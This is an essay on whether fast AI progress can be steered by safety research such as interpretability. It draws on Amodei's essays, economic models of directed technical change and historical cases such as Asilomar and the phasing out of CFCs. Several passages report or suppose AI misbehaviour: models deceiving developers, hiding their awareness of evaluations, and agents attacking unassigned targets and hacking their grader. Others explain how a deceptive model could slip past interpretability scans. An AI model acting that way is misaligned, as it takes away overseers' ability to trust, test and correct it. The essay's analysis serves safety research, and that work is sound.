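# Whether fast AI progress can be steered by safety research such as interpretability

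## The claim that AI can be steered but not stopped

Some artificial intelligence (AI) developers and researchers believe that people can steer AI progress but cannot stop it. They think people can make powerful systems safe without halting development by choosing what to build first, how to design it and where to use it. They most often point to interpretability research, which studies what happens inside an AI model while it works. Critics respond that AI is advancing too fast for such research to be ready in time, or that the research would fall short even with more time.

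Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the claim its best-known form in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published on 24 April 2025, when he wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He called AI's progress "inexorable", driven by forces too strong for anyone to stop. He wrote that people can still change the order in which they build things, the applications they choose and the details of how the technology reaches society. Gülen (2025), in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, reported the essay the next day as a warning that models were gaining power without becoming easier to interpret.

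He asserted that AI can't be stopped more than he argued it. His reasons are mostly in a footnote and a passage on China. He doubted that even companies within democracies could slow down together, because AI is worth so much money (he compared it to stopping a freight train with a toe). He also thought that if the United States and China reached powerful AI at the same moment, rivalry would rule out any slowdown. But he conceded in the same footnote that a slowdown might be "just barely possible" if compelling evidence of danger emerged, and he thought interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. The obstacle he described was therefore incentives, and he accepted that evidence might change them.

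Most of the dispute involves four terms, which one example can illustrate. Suppose a family gives an AI assistant access to its email and a bank card and asks for the cheapest flight to Rome. The assistant's *capabilities* are what it is able to do, whether or not it should, such as searching for fares, filling in forms and paying. Capabilities have grown quickly. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

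*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers intend, and also the research toward that goal. An assistant asked to book the cheapest flight is aligned if it reports that the cheap fare has sold out, but not if it buys a more expensive ticket and claims it was a bargain. Greater skill at booking would make a misaligned assistant worse. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* aims for models that do not cause harm on their own and that follow the "Constitution", the company's written account of how Claude should behave. *Safety research* is broader and includes any work meant to make AI systems less dangerous, such as testing the booking assistant on a fake airline website before anyone gives it a real credit card. *Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a model. For example, a researcher might record the numbers the model computes while it writes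 "this was the cheapest fare" and look for a sign that the model represents the sentence as false.

### Why interpretability

A programmer writes the instructions that let a food-delivery app's customers tip the driver, but nobody writes such instructions for a language model. Developers choose a general architecture, the data and a training method, and training determines the rest. The computer scientist David Bau, interviewed in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, describes how training strengthens a network's connections when it gets an answer right and weakens them when it gets one wrong, billions of times over. Training produces billions of numbers that together do the job well, but no record of how they do it. For this reason Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic and pioneered interpretability, often says that such systems are grown more than built.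 His colleague Emmanuel Ameisen, on O'Reilly's podcast *Generative AI in the Real World*, compares interpretability research to biology, because researchers switch off one part of a model and see whether a behaviour stops, much as they would with a mouse.

Amodei considers this ignorance essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, counters that engineers ran steam engines long before thermodynamics explained them. That seems fair as history, but Amodei's case for interpretability rests largely on the worry that an AI model could behave differently because it was being inspected, which a steam engine could not do.

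Amodei argues that training might produce a tendency to deceive that no developer intended. Developers look for it by questioning the model and watching what it does, but deception would undermine these tests. He compares them to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be somewhat informative, but no one should rely on it. Evidence from inside the model would not depend on what the model says about itself.

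In April 2025 he conceded that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world settings, only somewhat artificial experiments. The worry about tests has since become more concrete. Anthropic built a tool that translates a model's internal numbers into English. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the tool's output suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognized a safety test as a test without mentioning this in its written reasoning. A trained network produces these translations, so they are evidence but may not be accurate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, may be more common than the company believes.

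Amodei blames opacity for the difficulty of preventing misuse, as well as for the problem of deception. Developers put filters on models to keep them from helping with, say, biological weapons, but they learn that a filter can be bypassed only when someone bypasses it. If developers could see inside the models, he suggests, they might be able to block all such workarounds systematically and determine what dangerous knowledge a model has.

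### An "MRI for AI" by 2027

Amodei wanted the equivalent of a hospital scanner for AI models, and researchers had taken some steps towards one. They first hoped to match each neuron (a unit of the network) with a single concept, but most neurons responded to a mix of unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder, a small second network, can split the resulting activity into separate "features" that people can try to name. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, but Amodei guessed that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. Researchers then began tracing how features affect one another. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature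 for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with one for "capital" to produce the answer "Austin".

The "MRI for AI" would extend this to a general check-up, with a high probability of catching tendencies to lie or seek power, weak points in the safeguards, and many other problems. Developers would use it as a doctor does, scanning a model, treating the problems and scanning again. The scan is useful because it is independent of training, like an exam whose questions the student has not seen. Amodei warns in a footnote that training a model directly on the scanner's readings would destroy that independence, and a clean result would no longer mean much. Even repeated scanning during one training run would weaken it, though far more slowly. Developers would therefore have to limit how much they let the scanner's findings guide training.

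Anthropic's stated goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei allowed five to ten years for the full scanner, a more ambitious goal, but expected that very powerful AI might come as early as 2026 or 2027. The essay gives no measure for "reliably" or "most", and nobody has a complete list of the problems in a model, so it is hard to say what would count as success.

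By the end of 2026, the signs were mixed. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts how optimism about features faded in 2024 and 2025. Different teams mapping the same model got different maps, features turned out to be vaguer than their labels, and lie detectors built from them generally did no better than simpler methods. The overview also describes the field as exciting again. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks neurons may be far easier to read than everyone supposed. His example is a neuron in an image model that researchers had long thought responded to a senseless mix of cats and cars. When he looked again, he found that it responds to V shapes. *The Beauty of Something Grown* reports his idea sympathetically but warns that he may well be wrong.

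Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how models work, and now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic's roadmap, as updated on 19 October 2026, describes interpretability as an important part of how the company assesses alignment, with evidence from it in all recent system cards (the reports that accompany new models). The roadmap's public version does not list the 2027 detection goal among its targets, but it has redactions, so the omission does not prove that Anthropic dropped the goal. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that his company still understood only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside its models (quoted in Infobae, *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció*, 2026).

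### Three levers

In 2025, Amodei proposed three ways to help interpretability win what he called a race with model intelligence. One was more research. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to assign more people to it, and he invited academics, especially neuroscientists, to join because much of the work doesn't need a vast computing budget. He added that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, which could give rivals a reason to invest in it too.

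He also wanted light transparency rules that would make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposed making the scans themselves compulsory, arguing that nobody yet knew what such a law should require.

The remaining measure, and the one that would gain time, was export controls on advanced chips to China. Amodei thought well-enforced controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could "spend" part of it on improving interpretability before building the most powerful systems. This is already a plan to slow down at the decisive moment, provided that democracies are ahead. It is closer to his later essays on pacing than the bus image suggests.

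In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz relays an exchange in which Amodei counted Anthropic's support for export controls and for SB 53, a Californian transparency law, among the stands the company had taken. His critic, Nathan Calvin, pointed out that the company had also dropped its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk.

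### What "steering" can mean

People who say AI can be steered may mean any of three activities, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

People who say AI can be steered but not stopped may mean choosing what to build first. A government might fund tools for monitoring AI agents before anyone deploys those agents widely. Speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones is called differential technological development. Amodei's wish for interpretability to mature before the most powerful models arrive is an example. This policy needs many actors to work, because a competitor can always build things in a different order.

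People who say AI can be steered may mean that developers can shape how a given system turns out by choosing its training data, rewards and safeguards, and by finding and repairing its flaws. A single company can do this on its own. Interpretability fits most naturally into this kind of steering, though training a model on an interpretability tool's readings may make the tool less reliable.

People who say AI can be steered may also mean that a company can decide whether to release a system, to whom, and with which functions. To do this, the company must know enough about the system to judge it, and be willing to forgo revenue if the judgement is unfavourable. Controlling release also doesn't prevent the damage a system can do before it becomes a product. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's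 agents attacked outside targets that nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their performance.

### Four positions

The disagreement is easier to follow with the main answers side by side.

- Steering suffices. Careful design, testing and interpretability can make powerful AI safe at whatever speed it arrives. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* comes close to this, expressing the belief that researchers can build the necessary tools before anyone widely deploys superintelligent models (Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has an interest in the answer).
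- Steering works only with pacing, that is, with a deliberate slowing of capabilities, short of a halt, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei has held this since September 2026, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, covered on 30 November, he still called stopping "infeasible and undesirable".
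- Only a halt is safe enough. Developers should stop building more capable systems, for a time or for good. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, records this among the reactions to Amodei's call for pacing.
- Nobody can choose the course of technology at all. Competition and profit settle the direction as well as the speed, and the bus has no steering wheel.

Not everyone holds one of these positions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but denies that good operations and moderate caution will be enough for what comes later. This is an objection to the first position and to some versions of the second, but it is not a call for a halt.

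### What evidence could decide between them

History and theory are mainly relevant to the last position. If societies have redirected or delayed a profitable technology before, the claim that they never can is false, though a past case is little guide to how hard it would be with AI. To judge whether a safety method is good enough, one must first work out how well it has to perform and by when. A detector that catches nine in ten flaws might be adequate for a travel assistant but inadequate for a system that could do great harm with a single opportunity.

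In controlled experiments, researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask others to find it. Because the researchers know the right answer, these experiments can show that detection is possible, but they don't show whether the same tools would find a flaw that nobody planted. In work on frontier models, the most capable of their day, nobody knows the right answer in advance, but one can ask whether a finding changed a training run or delayed a release.

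Measurements of pace compare the growth of capabilities with the growth of safety tools. A widening gap would be evidence against the view that steering suffices at any speed. The gap might still close if AI systems can do much of the safety research themselves, so trials of automated research are relevant too. The slowdowns of 2026 test the claim that AI progress is "inexorable". A company that delays a training run shows that delay is possible, at least for a while and with some sacrifice. What its researchers got done during the delay is the most direct evidence of how useful extra time is.

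## Theory and history: whether the direction of a technology can be chosen

The idea behind Amodei's bus dates back to at least 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to prevent people from developing it, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. Bans are hardest to enforce when a technology needs neither rare materials nor large factories. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals can work even if a few factories break it, but a single violation could be fatal if the banned technology were a weapon that copied itself in the wild.

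Bostrom thought that people could still affect how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps their order. He called the policy of trying to do so differential technological development. It included slowing dangerous technologies as well as speeding up protective ones. In biology, for example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to come early and biological weapons as late as possible.

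He later generalized the pessimistic half of this as the technological completion conjecture, which he repeated in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It holds that unless scientific and technological effort more or less stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, but it doesn't specify when or in what order. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points out that the order could matter a great deal even if the conjecture is true. People could have developed vaccines before they crossed oceans, and if they had, the New World might have escaped its great epidemics.

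The policy doesn't determine whether AI should be developed before or after other technologies. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) among the technologies worth promoting, because it could help with other dangers. Sandberg describes a trade-off between the risk of moving to a world with such AI and the risk of staying in one that remains exposed to pandemics and other threats. People who accept the policy can therefore disagree about whether AI should come sooner, but they have much less reason to disagree that a method of making it safe should be found before it arrives.

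### What kind of technology interpretability is

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) applied Bostrom's idea by advising research funders and regulators to advance safety, defensive and substitute technologies and to delay technologies that increase risk. This requires anticipating a technology's effects and changing its timing, both of which they judged "sometimes viable". The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, 2024), keeps that judgment.

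Sandberg, one of the co-authors, defines three kinds of technology that reduce risk. A safety technology modifies another technology to make it less harmful, as when a coal plant captures its carbon. A defensive technology protects people from a dangerous technology without changing it, as a vaccine does. A substitute does the same job with less risk, as solar panels can when they replace coal.

Sandberg doesn't classify interpretability, but by his definitions it is mainly a safety technology. Developers use it to find and repair flaws in a model, which modifies the model. He also counts tools for checking compliance as safety technologies, which includes tools that scan a model before release. Interpretability research would produce a substitute only if it led to a model that people could understand from the start and that did the same work as an opaque one.

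The classification matters because a safety technology helps only if the owner of the dangerous technology installs it. An outsider cannot add an interpretability tool to a company's private model, whereas anyone can develop a vaccine without permission from the person who made the virus. Sandberg illustrates this risk with the permissive action link, an electronic lock that the United States began putting on nuclear weapons in the 1960s. The military resented the locks and was slow to adopt them, and according to one account it may have set the codes to all zeros.

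Slowing dangerous technologies, as Bostrom's policy recommends, also takes much more cooperation than speeding up protective ones. It works only if nearly everyone able to build the dangerous technology holds back. The more independent developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them will misjudge the danger and go ahead, a problem that Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas named the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg observes that the same effect helps protective research, since one willing funder can start it even if all the others mistakenly decline. A single company or foundation can therefore speed up interpretability research, but it can't by itself stop others from building powerful models first.

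Sandberg adds that speeding up a protective technology is likely to work when it acts directly on the problem, people can agree on whether it works, and researchers already have a technical core to improve. Interpretability meets the first condition fairly well, since it examines the model that might be dangerous. It does worse on the second because Amodei set no measure of success for his 2027 goal. Whether the field has a technical core was still in dispute in 2026.

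### How profit directs research

Changing the order in which technologies are developed means changing what researchers work on, and most researchers work on what someone will pay for. Economists study this as directed technical change. Daron Acemoglu developed the theory in papers published in 1998 and 2002, and *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) applied it to energy.

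Their model has two inputs, "clean" and "dirty", which firms combine to make everything else. Each period, every scientist chooses whether to improve the machines that make the clean input or those that make the dirty one. A scientist who succeeds gets a patent for one period and earns the profits from the better machine. Scientists therefore compare the profits they can expect from each kind of research:

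$$\frac{\Pi_c}{\Pi_d}=\frac{\eta_c}{\eta_d}\times\left(\frac{p_c}{p_d}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\times\frac{L_c}{L_d}\times\frac{A_c}{A_d}$$

The left side is the expected profit from clean research divided by the expected profit from dirty research. If this ratio is above 1, scientists go to clean research. On the right side, η is the chance that a research project succeeds, and the other ratios are the forces of interest.

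- The price term compares what the two inputs sell for. The scarcer input, usually the backward one, fetches a higher price, which draws scientists towards it. (The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how much production depends on machines as opposed to labour.)
- The market-size term compares the number of workers who use each kind of machine. A larger workforce buys more machines.
- The productivity term compares how good the machines already are. Scientists build on earlier work, so a 10% improvement to a good machine is worth more than a 10% improvement to a poor one.

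The outcome depends on how easily firms can replace one input with the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and the market-size and productivity terms together outweigh the price term. Scientists then work on whichever technology is ahead, which increases its lead. Dirty technology starts ahead, so without intervention all research is dirty, dirty production grows without limit, and the environment eventually collapses.

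A numerical example with invented figures shows how a government can break this cycle. Suppose clean machines are half as productive as dirty ones, both kinds of research are equally likely to succeed, α is one third and the elasticity is 4, so the inputs are close substitutes. Whichever technology the scientists work on improves by 10% a year. The clean input's price is then about 1.6 times the dirty input's, and raising this ratio to the exponent gives a price term of 2. The market-size term is ¼ and the productivity term is ½. The product of the three terms is ¼, so a scientist can expect only a quarter as much from clean research as from dirty.

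A subsidy has to multiply the profits from clean research by 4.4 to move all the scientists into it. The factor is slightly more than four because the dirty machines would also improve during the year. Once the scientists move, clean machines improve by 10% a year, while dirty ones don't improve. After eight years the clean machines are about 7% better. By then, the scientists' earlier work has made clean research more profitable even without the subsidy, so they will stay when the government ends it.

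Now suppose the government waits five years before it acts, while dirty machines go on improving.

| | Start now | Start after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of clean machines, relative to dirty | 50% | 31% |
| Profit from clean research, relative to dirty | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Factor by which the subsidy must first raise clean profits | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Years of subsidy | 8 | 13 |
| Years of clean research needed to match the output from one more year of dirty research | 4 | 7 |

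The five-year delay adds five years to the subsidy, so clean technology becomes self-supporting ten years later. The last row shows the sacrifice, which is a period of slow growth while clean machines catch up. Acemoglu and colleagues show that this period lengthens as the gap widens. They also show that a wider gap adds more to it when the technologies are closer substitutes, so people who could most easily change course in the long run lose the most by waiting.

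There is good evidence that researchers respond to incentives in this way. The economist David Popp found, in American patents from 1970 to 1994, that higher energy prices led to more energy-saving inventions. Another team found that makers of air conditioners concentrated on cutting prices while energy was cheap and stable, and on efficiency after the oil shocks. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) reviews the later literature and calls the evidence ample. This evidence supports the claim that incentives redirect research, but whether a temporary push is enough depends on the elasticity. In the model, if substitution is weaker, dirty production keeps growing even after all the scientists have moved, and only permanent regulation prevents collapse.

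### Whether this carries over to AI safety

Acemoglu and colleagues were writing about energy, so applying their result to AI is an inference. In their optimistic case, the subsidy can end because buyers come to prefer the clean product. Buyers can't choose safety research over a capable model in the same way. Safety and capability look more like complements, goods that are worth more together than apart. An interpretability tool has no use without a model to inspect, and a very capable agent has limited use if nobody trusts it with a bank card.

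When two technologies are complements, the price and market-size effects both favour the less advanced one, and scientists move to it without a subsidy until it catches up. The same could happen with AI safety if businesses refuse to deploy agents until they are reliable, because developers could then make money by making them reliable. Amodei's hope of turning interpretability into a commercial advantage depends on this kind of demand. But customers pay for safety that benefits them. A bank will pay to stop an agent losing the bank's money, and has little reason to pay for protection against a rare disaster that would mostly hit other people, so research on preventing such disasters would still need outside support.

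The same case is much gloomier in the climate model. The economy can't grow unless dirty production grows with it, a temporary subsidy changes nothing in the long run, and people can avoid disaster only by ending growth. But the model assumes that each unit of dirty production always does the same damage, and the purpose of safety research is to reduce the damage, so it doesn't follow that only a halt would make AI safe. Safety research is more like carbon capture than solar power. Continued growth in capabilities could be tolerable if safety research reduced the danger at least as fast as new capabilities added to it, though we can't tell from the theory whether it will.

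It does suggest that support for safety research would have to continue indefinitely, because developers may abandon coal for solar but will not abandon capabilities for safety. An exception would be a highly capable model designed to be interpretable from the start. It would compete directly with opaque models, so temporary funding might be enough to make it viable without further help. But it would start far behind them, and delaying support does the most harm when the gap is large.

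### Acting before anyone knows the harm

Early action is cheap in this theory partly because the government already knows which technology is dirty. Governments often don't know in advance what harm a new technology will do. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people could change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms, workers and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

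Sandberg gives an example of how people can fail to foresee a technology's uses. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to design surfaces that reflect little radar. Military censors saw no value in his work and let him publish it, and American engineers used a translation in designing a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks people can anticipate harms more reliably when they come from a defining feature of the technology, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. For instance, he expected larger language models to enable new kinds of scams because smaller models already had some of the necessary skill. A tendency for models to deceive their developers would be harder to foresee if it appeared only in more capable models.

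In Collingridge's terms, interpretability is an attempt to learn about a technology's harms sooner. Amodei hoped it would supply the compelling evidence that might make a slowdown possible. It does nothing about the other half of the dilemma, which is that a technology is hard to change once people depend on it. A company can learn that its model is flawed after millions of customers have built their work around it. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. Genus adds that Collingridge's ideas about openness and accountability could do much for today's work on responsible innovation, which has largely neglected accountability.

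### Technologies that people redirected

Biologists came close to escaping the dilemma in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as inserting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that matched the risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into guidelines in June 1976 and made them a condition of its grants.

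The process took about two years, and it is the case most like Amodei's later idea of pacing. The scientists used the time partly to develop a safety technology, weakened strains of bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The feared hazards never appeared, and NIH relaxed its rules over the following years. However, the people who agreed to wait were mostly academics who depended on public grants. Genentech, the firm that did most to commercialize the technique, was founded only in 1976. Sandberg finds that bans generally restrain research more easily than they restrain technologies already in use, because researchers work openly and need funding and a good reputation.

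Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were already a large business in 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most of their use in spray cans in 1978, but a global treaty, the Montreal Protocol, came only in 1987, two years after British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. Governments then tightened the treaty repeatedly, and rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996, 22 years after the warning.

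The replacement of CFCs is a small-scale example of directed technical change. Substitutes were possible, and the prospect of regulation led manufacturers to look for them. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely, and revived it in 1986, when a treaty looked likely. The episode also supports Bostrom's point about imperfect bans. In 2018 scientists reported that someone was making the banned gas CFC-11 again, and others later traced much of it to eastern China. The emissions then fell, and the ozone layer kept recovering. However, some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

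With solar power, governments relied less on prohibition and more on money. The first practical solar cell dates from 1954, but for decades panels cost far too much for ordinary use. In 2000 Germany guaranteed producers of solar electricity a fixed price for twenty years. Other countries adopted similar policies, and Chinese firms built factories to meet the demand. Sandberg reports that the price of panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by almost 90%. By 2020 the International Energy Agency described the best solar projects as some of the cheapest sources of electricity in history.

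So subsidies can make a substitute competitive without further support, as the theory predicts. This took roughly twenty years from the German law, and longer counting earlier public research. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still reached a record in 2024, which shows that a government can speed up a protective technology and still not reduce the danger in time.

People set the direction of nuclear power without quite meaning to. In the 1950s engineers had several promising kinds of reactor. The US Navy chose one cooled by ordinary water for its submarines and launched the first, the *Nautilus*, in 1954. The first large American civilian power station, which opened at Shippingport in 1957, used a design that came out of the naval programme. Builders and operators gained experience with these light-water reactors, which made later ones cheaper and less risky to order. France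 gave up its own gas-cooled design for light water in 1969. In a 1990 study, the economist Robin Cowan argued that light water may not have been the best choice for civilian power, and that early military support gave it a lead that other designs could not overcome.

An early buyer chose which reactor the world would use, which is evidence that the form of a technology isn't fixed in advance. Fifteen years later, the choice was very hard to undo. By analogy, a large early AI customer, such as a government, might influence how developers design their systems, but only while more than one design is still competitive.

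Scientists and governments have also mostly held back from using gene-edited embryos to create babies, though some people clearly want the technology. In December 2015 an international summit on gene editing declared it irresponsible to proceed until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. The same month the US Congress barred regulators from considering trials. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui went ahead anyway and announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison in December 2019. His experiments led to three births, and nobody has credibly claimed another since, though at least one American start-up raised money in 2025 to research embryo editing.

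### The determinist argument

Some people conclude from the history of technology that efforts to steer it make little difference. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and in roughly the same way, whatever it chooses now. They compare civilization to a stream that barriers may delay but can't keep from reaching the bottom of a valley. They founded Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate all work, and the essay ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs there.

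Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. Kelly (2010) had similarly concluded from such coincidences that inventions would appear in much the same order if history were replayed. Barnett and colleagues add that societies with no contact developed many of the same things. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, taxes and a professional army.

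These examples are good evidence that an invention rarely depends on one inventor. If Bell had not patented the telephone, someone else would have. The examples are much weaker evidence about the order in which inventions appear or the form they take. A list of simultaneous inventions leaves out the possible inventions that nobody pursued, so we can't use it to estimate how many there were. Sandberg points to "sleeping beauties", technologies such as the semaphore telegraph that people could have built long before anyone did. The Aztecs had no iron tools, guns or ocean-going ships. For a technology's effects on people, such differences matter at least as much as the similarities.

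Barnett and colleagues address the objection that people have restrained some technologies. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas do the same job at a similar cost. They think a better test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international pressure. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery failed in the nineteenth century, as did American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s. They accept that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but argue that a single generation of restraint is a weak test because cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country any advantage.

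This is their best argument, and it fits most of the evidence. CFCs had substitutes and cloning has few customers, and the restraints on both held. Nuclear weapons fit the argument less well than the essay suggests. Sandberg counts the effort to limit their spread as a partial success, which governments achieved mainly through political pressure but also by controlling materials and equipment. Most countries that could have built nuclear weapons have not done so.

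Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, collected cases that fit the determinist view less well in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Her examples include genetically modified food, gene drives (which spread a chosen gene through a wild population), geoengineering and much medical research. From the 1970s to the 2000s, she writes, American regulators kept researchers from testing strep A vaccines on people, although the disease killed about half a million people a year. She was especially struck by human genetic modification, which countries have barely pursued even though it might make them more competitive and no treaty binds them all. These cases are evidence against the claim that people always build what is valuable, because people gave up large benefits, often for reasons that look poor in hindsight. They don't show that anyone gave up a quick and overwhelming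 advantage, which Barnett and colleagues say nobody does.

Despite its title, the essay also accepts that people may be able to delay a transformative technology or regulate its use. It denies only that they can forgo it altogether. Steering and pacing require only delay and regulation. jodi7768 argues in *The inevitability fetish* that knowing something is inevitable doesn't tell us what shape it will take, and that "you can't stop it" doesn't imply "you should speed it up". Even a reader who leans towards determinism may reject the inference from inevitability to acceleration. keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, agrees that a society's technology largely shapes the society, but finds almost no argument in the essay for its claim that full automation would turn out well.

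Other critics reject the determinism itself. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, concedes that humanity is not a well-coordinated agent now, but objects that the essay rules out its ever becoming one. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, argues that differential technological development is achievable. History gives Kulveit some support, since the 1987 Montreal Protocol led the whole world to give up a profitable family of chemicals, which no earlier treaty had done.

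### How far the cases reach

Both sides select their examples, with believers in restraint citing Asilomar and determinists citing the telephone. Nobody has a complete list of tempting technologies, so we can't calculate how often restraint succeeds. Such a list would be hard to make because technologies that people decided not to build leave few records. The case of CFCs is enough to refute the claim that nobody can ever redirect a profitable technology, but selected successes can't show how likely the next attempt is to work.

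Comparing successful bans with failed ones is more informative, and Sandberg did this for about twenty attempts. None was fully effective, but bans tended to work when the technology needed large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people wanted it, or when there was a single point of decision and enforcement. They tended to fail when people could develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives were strong, or when many parties were involved.

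AI is a hard case by these standards, although its training is easier to watch than cloning or drug-making. Developers train the most capable models in enormous data centres, which are difficult to hide and depend on specialized chips. But a finished model is a file that people can copy, like the encryption software that escaped American controls. Several companies and at least two governments are also racing one another. Demand for AI is immense, which is why Sandberg thought finding ways to make it safe was more plausible than restricting it.

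AI also differs from the successful cases financially. CFCs brought in only a small part of DuPont's revenue, and the company could hope to sell the replacements. Berg and his colleagues risked a delay to their research. A company that depends on selling its most capable model would be holding back its main product, which investors have already funded.

Speed may be the greater problem. The Asilomar process took two years, in a small field with little commercial pressure. Replacing CFCs took 22 years, and subsidized solar power took about twenty to become cheap. By Amodei's 2025 estimates, his full scanner might come years after very powerful AI. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and note that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They offer this gap as proof that inventions follow quickly once they are possible.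 It also suggests how much time safety research might have, and is about as long as the lead Amodei hoped democracies could use for safety. Even if a two-year delay is normal, the historical cases don't show whether people could lengthen it, or whether safety researchers could finish anything useful in that time.

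## What safety research would have to deliver, and by when

Two years would be plenty for some kinds of safety research and far too short for others, so it matters what the research has to achieve before a dangerous system exists. Suppose the developer of the flight-booking assistant has a scanner that looks inside the model before release. The developer can use it to steer the outcome only if five things are true.

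Safety research has to find most of the dangerous problems in a model. That is stricter than Anthropic's 2027 goal of detecting "most model problems", because a detection tool could meet that goal by finding ninety-nine harmless quirks in an AI assistant while missing its tendency to overspend on a credit card and hide it.

The scanner also has to work on models more capable than the ones researchers used to build it, because developers will rely on it for later models. For example, a lie detector built from examples of clumsy lies may fail on skilful ones.

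The scanner must stay reliable when developers use it during training. A developer who rewards a model for looking safe may get a safe model or one that only looks safe, which is why Amodei advised against training on the scanner's readings. Even without such training, a deceptive model can pass by chance if it is retrained and tested repeatedly. Suppose the scanner misses 5% of deceptive models, and the developer retrains a deceptive assistant after each alarm. If retraining changes the assistant's internals slightly but leaves the deception in place, each new version has an independent 5% chance of passing. After 14 attempts, there is a 51% chance that one of them has passed, in which case the developer would release a deceptive model with a clean result.

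Safety research has to deliver results before the decision they should inform. For an ordinary product, that decision is whether to release it. If a model could do damage while running inside the company, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked outside targets, the results are needed earlier, before the company decides whether to run the model at all.

Someone must also be able and willing to act on bad news. Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, treated this as a separate task in *The Checklist* (2024), his account of what the company would have to accomplish for AI to go well. He wanted Anthropic to prepare for a pause because an unplanned one could ruin its finances and morale. He also proposed testing any company's safety policy by asking what would happen if another developer adopted it and put someone in charge who thought the dangers were mostly nonsense. Under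 a well-written policy, that developer should still behave safely, or at least fail where everyone can see it. Bowman thought the most urgent need that Anthropic couldn't meet by itself was for trusted outside organizations to judge companies' safety claims.

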